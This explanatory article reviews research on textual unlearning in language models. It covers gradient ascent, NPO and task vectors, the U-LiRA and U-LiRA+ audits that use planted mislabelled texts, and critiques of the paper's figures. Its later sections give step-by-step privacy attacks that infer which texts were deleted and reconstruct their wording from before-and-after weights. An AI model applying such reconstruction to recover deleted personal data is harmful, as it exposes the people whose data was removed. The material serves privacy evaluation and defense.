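# "Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning": auditing whether a language model has forgotten a text

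## What it means for a language model to forget a text, and how forgetting is checked

Textual unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if certain texts had never been in its training data. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that common unlearning methods fail to erase a text and open new ways for it to leak. After unlearning by the usual methods that take little compute, a strict audit using deliberately mislabelled texts could still, in the worst case, identify over 70% of the unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%. Someone who could compare the model before and after unlearning could infer which texts had been unlearned and, with access to the weights, reconstruct much of their wording. The six authors, from Zhejiang University and ETH Zurich, first posted the paper in June 2024, revised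 it in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

When a company trains a language model on a customer's message, training slightly changes the model's numerical weights to make the message's words more probable. Each of the two models that Du and colleagues tested has more than a billion weights. Deleting the message from the company's database doesn't change the weights, and the model holds no separate record of the message to delete. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Du and colleagues read that right as covering data on which a model has already trained. *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) traces the research problem to the same right and describes its original aim as removing the data's influence, "not just its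 traces".

### Exact and inexact unlearning

The surest way to make a model forget a text is to retrain it without that text. This is called exact unlearning, or Retrain, and it repeats the training from the same starting point on everything except the forget set (the texts that the model should forget). Du and colleagues could do this because they started from ready-made models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b, and repeated only the fine-tuning, a short further course of training on at most a few thousand labelled comments. Retraining a large model from scratch is prohibitively expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4 once. A less expensive exact method splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted example.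 However, every shard needs enough data to produce a decent model, and the method multiplies the cost of running the system.

Retraining is the standard for judging unlearning methods that use less compute. Two training runs on the same data in a different order produce different weights, so the target is a distribution of models, and an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces looks like a draw from that distribution. Hayes and colleagues explain that measuring the distance between two sets of weights is a poor test of this, because two networks can have quite different weights and compute the same function. Auditors usually compare outputs instead.

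Inexact unlearning is a short further training run meant to approximate retraining with much less computation. Du and colleagues tested four methods, all of which updated every weight in the model at ten times the learning rate of the original fine-tuning. In the main audits, the forget set contained 32 or 24 texts and the batch size was 32, so with these settings one pass over the forget set is one update.

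**Gradient ascent.** Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct output $y$ for the input $x$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, on the intuition that unlearning is learning in reverse. Du and colleagues ran it for four passes. The loss has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights about as much as before, until the model produces gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

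One unlearning method maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model's outputs on the forget set and those of the original model. This pushes the outputs away from the original ones without specifying where they should go. At the start the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Something else (noise in training, or a second term in the loss) has to separate the models before the method can have any effect. Du and colleagues cite 2023 work by Chen and Yang for the method. According to Zhang and colleagues, that work combined the divergence with gradient ascent and with terms that protect the remaining data. Du and colleagues describe only the divergence term and a single pass.

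**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They treated each text in the forget set as a rejected response and dropped the preferred one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

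where the average runs over the forget set, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Write $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, which is what holds off the collapse. How soon it shrinks depends on $\beta$. Du and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, and at that value a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of the original still gets a weight of about 0.77, so in a run of seven passes their NPO may not have differed much from gradient ascent. The method remains in use: *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

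**Task vectors.** Ilharco and colleagues introduced these in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The developer first overfits a copy of the original model on the forget set, then subtracts the change that this produced:

$$M_{\text{unlearn}} = M_{\text{original}} - (M_{\text{reinforce}} - M_{\text{original}}).$$

If overfitting moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change from the original weight gives the unlearned model 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues used this subtraction to suppress a behaviour such as toxic writing, or to remove a whole skill such as reading text in images. Deleting a few dozen particular comments requires a more precise change to the model.

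### Membership inference and the single threshold

To check whether an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, auditors use membership inference, an attack borrowed from privacy research. The attacker tries to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data, which is possible because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. In an unlearning audit, the attacker instead tries to decide whether the model trained on a text and then unlearned it, or never trained on it at all. If even the best possible attacker can only guess, the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one on that text. Hayes and colleagues stress that a weak attacker's failure is little evidence of this.

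Most early audits used a weak membership inference attack. The auditor unlearns some training texts, collects an equal number of texts that the model never saw, and computes a score for each, typically the negative of the loss. The auditor then applies one threshold to all the texts and counts those that score above it as members of the training set. The result is usually summarized by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unlearned text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, so auditors treated an AUC near 50% as a pass.

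A method can pass this check and still leave some people exposed. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 unlearned texts, each from a different person, and 1,000 unseen ones. For 990 of the unlearned texts, the scores look just like those of the unseen texts, but the other ten score higher than any unseen text. The AUC is then 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100%, or 50.5%, so the method passes. But an attacker who sets the threshold just above the highest unseen score can identify those ten people without error. If unlearning had also overshot on ten of the other 990 texts, leaving them with scores lower than any unseen text, the AUC would be exactly 50%, with twenty people exposed.

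Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that, for membership inference in general, average accuracy does not show whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR) instead. TPR at 0.1% FPR is the share of unlearned examples that the auditor correctly identifies while wrongly flagging at most one unseen example in a thousand. In the first version of the example above, it is about 1.1%, made up of the ten exposed texts and perhaps one more identified by luck. Blind guessing would give 0.1%. A method that left all 1,000 texts very slightly more recognisable could have the same AUC of 50.5% but a TPR barely above the guessing rate, and would put nobody in that group in much danger. The measure needs a lot of data, because with fewer than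 a thousand scores from unseen examples, an FPR of 0.1% allows no false alarms.

Whichever measure is used, applying a single threshold to every text causes errors because texts differ in how predictable they are. For example, a stock phrase might have a loss of 1.0 if the model never saw it and 0.8 if the model unlearned it, while a rare street address might have losses of 5.0 and 4.0. A threshold of 2 labels the phrase a member and the address a non-member in either case. Thresholds of 0.9 for the phrase and 4.5 for the address classify both correctly. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), note that fitting the threshold to each example greatly strengthens the attack.

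### U-LiRA: a separate test for each example

To find the right threshold for one example, an auditor needs to know how models behave with and without it in their training data. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues estimates this by training shadow models, some on data that includes the example and some on data that doesn't. At low false-positive rates, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard it as the best membership inference attack at those rates. Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning as U-LiRA, which runs as follows for an example $x$ with label $y$.

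1. Draw a training set that contains the example, train a shadow model on it, and apply the unlearning method under audit to the example.
2. Train another shadow model on the same set without the example.
3. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ that it gives to $y$, and rescale it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The rescaling makes the scores approximately Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped.
4. Repeat with fresh training sets. Fit one Gaussian to the scores from the models that unlearned the example, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and another to the scores from the models that never saw it, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$.
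5. Get the same score, $o$, from the model under audit, and compute the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the audited model's score is more likely if the model unlearned the example than if it never saw it, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. Suppose the unlearned scores centre on 2.0 and the unseen ones on 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the audited model scores 1.8. The ratio is then about 27. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model once trained on the example is roughly 96%. To limit false alarms to one in a thousand, the auditor requires a ratio higher than 1.

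U-LiRA differs from LiRA only in the first step, where the shadow models unlearn the example after training on it. This lets the test catch overshoot too, since the score of a text that has become suspiciously improbable fits the Gaussian for models that unlearned it better than the one for models that never saw it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate detects more than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. U-LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow a Gaussian. Hayes and colleagues show a case in which unlearning produced scores that a Gaussian fits badly. A weak result from U-LiRA can therefore still make the unlearning method look more effective than it is. The auditor also needs the training procedure and data similar to the original, which is more than most real attackers have.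 Hayes and colleagues defend assuming this access by arguing that privacy is a worst-case property.

Their main experiment, in 2024, used 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier. Half of the resulting 10,240 models served as shadow models and half as targets. Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-classifier attack both told members from non-members with over 78% accuracy. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the older single-classifier attack fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order, so the older one, which needs less computation, could still help to choose between methods even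 though it was a poor measure of how well any of them worked. Unlearning also made some of the forgotten pictures easier to detect than before. One method had the same effect on nearly 70% of the pictures that were not meant to be removed.

Hayes and colleagues then tested a language model, fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 of their own: random strings, invented private details, and false or adversarial answers. They unlearned one group of 100 at a time, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on the remaining data. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except the random strings. With further training on the remaining data, the random strings were hardest to detect after two passes. By the tenth, they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model now assigned them abnormally low probabilities.

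The language test was much smaller than the image test, with ten shadow models on each side. Its "never seen" models had trained on none of the 300 extra examples, while the unlearned models had trained on all 300 and unlearned only 100, so some of the difference U-LiRA detected may have come from the other 200. Hayes and colleagues also reported average accuracy, which cannot show how many examples an attacker could identify with near certainty. Du and colleagues kept the per-example test and reported the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

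## Auditing the unlearned model with planted mislabelled examples

U-LiRA builds a separate test for each example but doesn't specify which examples to test. Auditors usually pick both the unlearned and the unseen texts at random from the same source. Du and colleagues argue that this choice weakens the audit before any unlearning happens. Their version, U-LiRA+, uses deliberately mislabelled texts instead.

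### False memory

A model that has learned a task well also does well on texts it was not trained on. Du and colleagues call this "false memory", because the model behaves as if it had trained on those texts. The classifiers in their experiments correctly labelled about 94 or 95% of the comments they had trained on and 85–89% of new ones, so they would label most comments correctly whether or not they had trained on them. Overlap between texts makes false memory worse, because training on one comment also teaches the model something about others with similar wording.

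This leaves U-LiRA with little to detect. Before unlearning, it identified only 12 to 21% of the training comments at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If that figure drops to 2% after unlearning, the drop concerns at most about a fifth of the texts, because the auditor would have missed the rest even if the developer had done nothing.

The remedy comes from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, where Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr studied membership inference on CIFAR-10. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset, to work out how reliably an attacker could detect that a given picture was in the training data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detection rate was about 4% across the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed picture. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled (a person labelled "truck"), ambiguous or unusual (a boat on land).

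Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues looked for a group of examples that could stand in for the most exposed one. A random 500 pictures would give about 4% again. Even the 500 most exposed gave only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. But 500 pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels came close to the result for the single most exposed example, using only 64 models. A model is unlikely to give a picture a particular random wrong label unless it trained on that label, and learning one such label doesn't help it predict the others. Unusual pictures lack this second property. For example, boats on land stop being unusual for a model that trains on many of them.

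Du and colleagues apply the idea to text. Their example is the review "I love this movie so much!" with the label "negative". A normal model would give that label a low probability unless it had trained on the mislabelled review.

### The procedure

The auditor has to plant the mislabelled examples before training, so U-LiRA+ can test an unlearning method but not a model already in use. It works as follows.

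1. Draw $N$ examples from the same source as the training data and give each a wrong label.
2. Choose half of them at random to plant. The other half stay out of training and serve as the unseen examples.
3. Train a test model on an ordinary training set plus the planted half, then apply the unlearning method to the planted half.
4. For each of the $N$ examples, train shadow models and fit the two Gaussians as in U-LiRA, except that $p$ in the score is now the probability of the wrong label. The unlearned scores give a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the scores from models retrained without the example give $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$.
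5. Get the score $o$ from the test model. Let $h_1$ be the height at $o$ of the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $h_0$ the height there of the Gaussian for the never-seen case. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model unlearned the example is

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{h_1}{h_1+h_0}.$$

6. Compare the answers with the record of which examples went into training, and report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

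Du and colleagues count the unlearning as successful if this rate is zero or nearly zero. Their pseudocode returns "unlearned" whenever the probability exceeds one half, although a false-positive rate of 0.1% normally requires a stricter cut-off.

In an invented example, an older person's comment goes into the training data with the label "young". Models that never saw it score around −2, with a standard deviation of 1, so they give "young" a probability of about 12%. Models that trained on the comment and then unlearned it score around 0.5, with the same standard deviation, so they give "young" about 62%. The test model scores 0.2. Without the constant that both Gaussians share, their heights at 0.2 are $e^{-0.3^2/2}\approx 0.956$ for "unlearned" and $e^{-2.2^2/2}\approx 0.089$ for "never seen". The probability that the model unlearned the comment is 0.956 / (0.956 + 0.089), or about 0.91.

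Now suppose a harsher unlearning method moves the unlearned scores to around −6, and the test model scores −5.5. The two heights become 0.882 and 0.002, and the probability rises to about 0.998. The auditor is surer than before, even though the model no longer shows any sign of having learned "young". It gives that label a probability of 0.4%, far less than a model that never saw the comment would. With only two labels, lowering the probability of the wrong one raises the probability of the correct one, so excessive unlearning leaves the model unusually confident in the correct label, which the auditor can detect.

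A text can therefore be detectable even when the model no longer remembers it. In their plain-language summary, Du and colleagues write that they could still detect "traces of the supposedly forgotten data" and that unlearning often fails to erase its target fully. Both invented models fail when judged against a retrained model, and both reveal that the developer unlearned this comment. But only the first still holds the wrong label, so it needs more unlearning, while the second needed less. An auditor could tell them apart by reporting whether the unlearned scores are above or below the never-seen ones. Du and colleagues report only the detection rate, which is better evidence that the model can be distinguished from one that never saw the text than that the text was not erased.

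With their settings, unlearning could plausibly overshoot. They fine-tuned with AdamW, an optimiser whose updates typically move a weight by about the learning rate. Fine-tuning took at most 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, which could move a weight by about 0.001 in total. If they also used AdamW for unlearning, the seven NPO updates made at 0.0001 to unlearn 32 texts could move a weight by about 0.0007, most of the distance it could move in fine-tuning.

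### Data, models and a shortcut

The audit needs texts that were not in the models' pre-training data, the general text used in the first stage of training. Du and colleagues took theirs from SynthPAI, a 2024 collection of comments by GPT-4-based agents playing people of assigned ages and incomes. From it they built SynthPAI-age, with 3,200 comments labelled "young" (20 or under) or "old" (over 50), and SynthPAI-inc, with 2,400 labelled by low or high income. To check that the comments were new to the models, they gave Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b half of each of 100 comments and had them generate the rest. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words of a reference text reappear in the output, was between 0.046 and 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was no sign that the models had been trained on the comments.

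The forget set was 1% of the data, 32 comments for age and 24 for income. Adding an equal number of unseen comments gave 64 audited examples for age and 48 for income. Training 85 separate shadow models for each of 64 examples would take 5,440 models, so Du and colleagues used a shortcut from Carlini and colleagues' original attack. Each model trains on a random half of the audited examples, unlearns that half, and then provides a score for all 64. They trained 100 models this way, 85 for fitting the Gaussians and 15 for testing, which gave about 42 scores per Gaussian.

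With the shortcut, the never-seen scores come from models that never saw this particular example but did train on others and unlearn them, instead of from retrained models. This removes a weakness of the language test by Hayes and colleagues, where only one of the two groups of models had trained on the extra examples. But the shortcut also lets an unlearning method pass if it damages a model so badly that the model gives much the same output for every comment, because planted and unseen comments then get similar scores. Du and colleagues report accuracy for the original models but not for the unlearned ones, so a low detection rate could mean either that the model forgot the examples or that unlearning broke it.

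### What the audits found

The table gives the percentage of unlearned examples that each audit identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate, with U-LiRA+ first and U-LiRA second. KL is the divergence-maximising method.

| | OPT, age | OPT, income | Pythia, age | Pythia, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 47.48 / 21.01 | 75.78 / 12.25 | 66.81 / 15.55 | 79.20 / 13.96 |
| Retrain | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
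| Gradient ascent | 17.23 / 1.63 | 7.12 / 8.26 | 59.03 / 12.61 | 57.83 / 14.25 |
| KL | 13.24 / 1.68 | 41.60 / 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.85 |
| NPO | 29.20 / 12.18 | 61.82 / 8.83 | 66.18 / 7.98 | 77.21 / 13.68 |
| Task vectors | 54.62 / 17.65 | 72.08 / 10.54 | 63.45 / 14.08 | 68.38 / 14.25 |

In the published paper, Du and colleagues use KL on OPT and the income data as their example. Detection under U-LiRA falls from 12.25% to 0.28%, which makes the unlearning look successful, but U-LiRA+ still detects 41.60%. Their February 2025 version instead used gradient ascent on OPT and the age data, where detection falls from 21.01% to 1.63% under U-LiRA and is 17.23% under U-LiRA+.

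Comparing 0.28% directly with 41.60% overstates the contrast, because the two audits test different examples and started from different levels. Relative to each audit's starting level, KL removed 98% of what U-LiRA could detect and 45% of what U-LiRA+ could. Gradient ascent in the February example removed 92% and 64%, respectively. U-LiRA still makes both methods look better than U-LiRA+ does, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

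In other settings the two audits agree, or disagree in the opposite direction. After NPO on Pythia and the income data, both rates were still within 3% of their starting values, so comparing U-LiRA's result with its own baseline would already have shown that NPO had achieved almost nothing by this measure. For gradient ascent on OPT and the income data, U-LiRA+ shows a 91% reduction and U-LiRA only 33%. Du and colleagues conclude that the existing audit significantly overestimates how well unlearning works, which fits KL on OPT well but isn't a general pattern in their results.

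The headline figure of over 70% comes from two of the sixteen combinations of inexact method, model and dataset: task vectors on OPT and NPO on Pythia, both with the income data. The median of the sixteen is about 56%, so the problem isn't confined to the worst cases. But KL on Pythia scored 0.21% and 0.00%, as low as retraining, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that inexact methods fail across settings. With task vectors on OPT and the age data, planted comments were easier to detect after unlearning (54.62%) than before (47.48%). Either overshoot or noise could produce this rise.

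Retrain is almost certain to pass the audit because the retrained model has trained on neither half of the audited examples, so its training gives no basis for distinguishing them. Its scores are useful as a control. The 0.63% on OPT and the age data corresponds to three chance detections among about 480 scores.

### How fine a measurement the audit allows

Fifteen test models with 32 unseen comments each give about 480 unseen scores on the age data, and with 24 each they give about 360 on the income data. Both totals are below a thousand, so the 0.1% limit allows no false alarms and the cut-off must be just above the highest unseen score. If the scores were independent, a new unseen example would exceed the cut-off on average about 0.2% of the time (1 in 481) on the age data and 0.3% on the income data. The scores aren't fully independent, because the same 64 or 48 comments recur across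 the fifteen models. One odd comment that keeps scoring high while unseen can raise the cut-off and lower the detection rate.

So the data can't confirm an error rate as low as 0.1%. The larger results are still evidence that an auditor can tell unlearned comments from unseen ones, since identifying 60 or 70% of the unlearned comments without a single false alarm among hundreds isn't luck. Differences of a few points between methods mean much less.

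Aerni and colleagues' rule is that the number of test models times the number of audited examples should far exceed one divided by the false-positive rate, or 1,000 here. Their own experiments used 64 models and 500 examples, which gives 32,000. Du and colleagues used 15 models and 64 examples on the age data, which gives 960, and their total on the income data was 720. Aerni and colleagues reached their total by testing each model in turn and using the other 63 as its shadow models. Doing the same with Du and colleagues' 100 models would have given 6,400 scores on the age data, about 3,200 of them for unseen examples. That would allow three false positives without training any more models.

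### What the planted comments stand for

The planted mislabelled comments are meant to show what could happen to the most exposed person in the data, so a detection rate of 70% on them doesn't mean that 70% of customers' deletion requests would fail. Aerni and colleagues showed that wrong labels approximate the worst case for ordinary image classifiers, but warned that the right choice of planted example depends on the training method, since a method that ignores labels can't memorise wrong ones. Du and colleagues cite the image result without repeating the comparison on text, so it is uncertain how well mislabelled comments approximate the worst case for a language model.

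In Du and colleagues' experiments, U-LiRA+ identified 47 to 79% of the planted comments before unlearning, well short of the 99.9% for the most exposed CIFAR-10 picture. One likely reason is that a short comment is a weaker clue to its writer's age or income than a film review is to the reviewer's opinion. The original models mislabelled 11 to 15% of new comments, so they would probably have given some of the planted comments the wrong label without training on them. Du and colleagues' description of mislabelled examples as "zero memory" is therefore only approximately true here.

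Du and colleagues took every audited comment from the same class, so every wrong label was the same. Unlearning 32 comments with the same label may push the model towards the other label in general, which would also change the scores of the unseen comments. Depending on how the scores of the unlearned and unseen comments shift, this could hide some of the difference that the audit is meant to detect. Drawing the comments from both classes would reduce the problem.

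The audit also covers only classification into two labels. Du and colleagues limit it this way because mislabelling offers a ready way to build worst-case examples for a classifier, while researchers have hardly explored the equivalent for a model that writes text. They add that membership inference on text generation remains poorly defined and lacks robust metrics. U-LiRA+ therefore measures whether a model has kept the link between a comment and one wrong label. It doesn't measure whether the model can still reproduce the comment's wording, which a chatbot's developer would also want to know.

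## Testing what the models before and after unlearning reveal together

U-LiRA+ tests only the unlearned model, and a retrained model passes. But a user may have saved the original model's answers, or a partner company may have kept its weights. Du and colleagues therefore also tested what attackers can learn by comparing the two versions, using two attacks called TULA (Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack). An attacker uses TULA-MI to infer which texts the developer unlearned and TULA-DR to reconstruct their wording.

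### How a perfectly erased text can leak

Suppose a comment has a loss of 0.2 under the old model. An attacker can't tell from this whether the model trained on the comment or the comment is just easy to predict. If a model retrained without the comment gives it a loss of 0.9, the comment isn't easy to predict, and the old model probably trained on it. LiRA needs shadow models for this comparison, but here the developer has supplied one by releasing the new model. The more closely the new model matches a retrained one, the more useful it is to the attacker. Retraining can therefore meet the definition of unlearning, which concerns only the new model, and still expose the text.

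TULA-MI assumes a user who can query the model both before and after unlearning. Since a developer normally replaces the old version, this user must have queried it with the text before the update and kept the result. The user already has the text, and learns only that the developer trained on it and later unlearned it, but even this can do harm. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, where knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. A developer could also compare the two versions' outputs to prove a deletion.

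TULA-DR assumes a partner organisation that has both sets of weights and wants to recover a text it has never seen. Ordinary users can be in a similar position when a model runs on their own devices. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) point out that some people are slow to download an update and others may have copied the old model. They name deletion under the GDPR as one of the cases they have in mind.

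### Inferring which texts the developer unlearned

Chen and colleagues showed that exact retraining can leak whether a deleted record was in the original training data. Their attacker trains pairs of shadow models, one with a record and one retrained without it, and then trains a classifier to recognise deleted records from the outputs of both models. Du and colleagues describe the earlier work as confined to images, but Chen and colleagues also used tabular data, which produced some of their largest effects. For a decision tree predicting income, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing, while the attack using both models reached 0.882. For a small neural network on the same data, the figures were 0.503 and 0.506, so how much retraining leaks evidently depends a great deal on the kind of model.

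Deleting many records together gave some protection. When the developer removed 0.2% of the training records at once instead of just one, the AUC against a logistic regression model fell from 0.972 to 0.842, because each record's effect was mixed with the others'.

The strict form of TULA-MI needs no shadow models. The attacker sees one score for a text from each version and flags the text if

$$|S_{\text{unlearn}}(x,y) - S_{\text{original}}(x,y)| > \gamma,$$

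where $S$ is the score and $\gamma$ a threshold. Du and colleagues tried three scores, all computed from the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct label: $p$ itself (confidence), $-\log p$ (cross-entropy), and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which they call hinge loss and which is the same rescaling that U-LiRA uses.

The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b and the age data, with 32 unlearned comments and 32 unseen ones. Each entry is the average number of unlearned comments found when one false alarm is allowed. If the scores were unrelated to membership, this number would be about two.

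| Method | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 4.55 | 27.55 | 4.45 | 27.55 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.25 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| KL | 10.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| NPO | 10.55 | 5.85 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| Task vectors | 13.95 | 4.7 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than the inexact methods, but this depends on which score the attacker uses. Retraining is by far the most exposed of the five methods under cross-entropy and the least exposed under either of the other two scores. When each method is judged by its most revealing score, retraining is still the most exposed, but only by 27.55 comments found to 21.75 for NPO. The same two methods rank highest in the smaller test, with 16 unlearned comments, where the figures are 11.4 and 9.5. In the larger test, an attacker who picked one of the three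 scores at random would find about 12 comments on average after retraining, gradient ascent, NPO or task vectors.

The hinge score's sensitivity to small changes when $p$ is near 1 may explain part of the reversal. If $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.60, cross-entropy changes by 0.46 and the hinge score by 2.5. If $p$ falls from 0.999 to 0.99, cross-entropy changes by only 0.009, but the hinge score still changes by 2.3. Two training runs can easily differ that much on a text the model predicts with near certainty, so small random differences could obscure the effect of retraining on the hinge score. This doesn't explain the result for confidence, which changes by 0.35 in the first case and 0.009 in the second. Confidence therefore separates the two cases about as well as cross-entropy does, yet it found 4.55 comments, compared with 27.55 for cross-entropy. Because that gap is unexplained, the 27.55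 figure is weak support for a general claim about retraining.

The counts also depend on a well-chosen threshold. Setting $\gamma$ to allow exactly one false alarm requires knowing which comments were unlearned, and a real attacker who sees only two scores per text has no such list to tune it on. One false alarm among 32 unseen comments is a false-alarm rate of about 3%, roughly 30 times the 0.1% used in the audits.

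In the relaxed form, the attacker knows the model's architecture, has similar data, and sees the model's logits (its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities). For each target text, the attacker trains some shadow models on data that includes the text, then unlearns it. The attacker trains others without the text and unlearns a random comment instead, so that both groups have been through unlearning. For each shadow model, the attacker records the target's logit before unlearning, its logit after, and the difference. A classifier trained on these three features then uses the same features from the real pair of models to predict whether the target text was unlearned.

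This attack found over 18% of the unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%, and did better than both LiRA and the attack by Chen and colleagues. Du and colleagues attribute the gain over Chen and colleagues to building a separate test for each text, and the gain over LiRA to learning a boundary instead of assuming Gaussian scores. However, U-LiRA had already identified 12 to 21% of ordinary training comments in the original models at the same nominal error rate. Much of the 18% may therefore be detectable from the original model alone, with unlearning exposing the rest.

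### Reconstructing a text from the change in weights

Someone with the weights from before and after unlearning can try to reconstruct the deleted data from the difference. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for images. An inexact unlearning method that takes one gradient step on the deleted image changes the weights in the direction of that image's gradient. The attacker starts with a dummy image, computes its gradient on the old model, and adjusts its pixels until the gradient matches the direction of the weight change.

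When a single image had been unlearned this way, the main object in the reconstruction was usually recognisable. After exact retraining, the attack mostly failed because the randomness of a second training run changes the weights in ways unrelated to the missing image. It succeeded against retraining only with training sets of 4 to 16 images. Hu and colleagues also inferred the class of the unlearned images through an API, and inexact unlearning again leaked more. When half of a class was removed, they identified the class in ten of ten cases after inexact unlearning and in seven of ten after retraining.

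TULA-DR adapts the reconstruction to text, where the attacker can't adjust words by small amounts as one can pixels. Trying every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Du and colleagues instead search among embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens.

1. Subtract the new weights from the old to get the difference $\Delta\theta$.
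2. Start with a random embedding for each token position and a random label.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ that the unlearning algorithm would produce for this candidate on the old model.
4. Adjust the candidate to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{g\cdot\Delta\theta}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}.$$

5. Repeat until the candidate settles, then convert the embeddings back into tokens.

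The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the weight difference were (0.02, −0.01), a candidate with gradient (4, −2) would have a loss of 0, and one with gradient (1, 2) would have a loss of 1. The loss depends only on the vectors' directions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the size of the developer's updates.

Many embeddings that lower this loss don't correspond to any real token, so two constraints keep the search near embeddings that do. A penalty pulls the average length of the candidate's embedding vectors towards the vocabulary average. Clipping then keeps each number in an embedding between the lowest and highest values found in that position among real tokens.

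In the main test, the original model had trained on 1,000 texts, and the developer unlearned one of them. The table shows the percentage of that text's words that the attack recovered (ROUGE-1), with the age data first and the income data second.

| Method | Pythia-1.4b | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.0 / 81.9 | 43.6 / 38.1 |
| KL | 78.8 / 65.8 | 15.1 / 17.4 |
| NPO | 69.6 / 74.3 | 32.1 / 31.3 |
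| Task vectors | 81.9 / 72.6 | 41.3 / 47.0 |

The paper reports "over 80%" for Pythia, but the figure is that high in three of the eight settings, and the mean is about 76%. For OPT, Du and colleagues report an average of 40%, but the eight figures average about 33%. Even the lowest figure is above the 5 to 7% the models scored when completing comments they had never seen, though that is a different task.

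ROUGE-1 ignores word order. If the original were "my knees hurt after the school run", a reconstruction reading "knees my hurt run after school" would score 86% while containing none of the original's pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-2, which counts such pairs, was 32 to 67% on Pythia and 2 to 22% on OPT. So the attack often recovered readable phrases from Pythia but mostly scattered words from OPT, which can still be damaging if they include a name or an illness.

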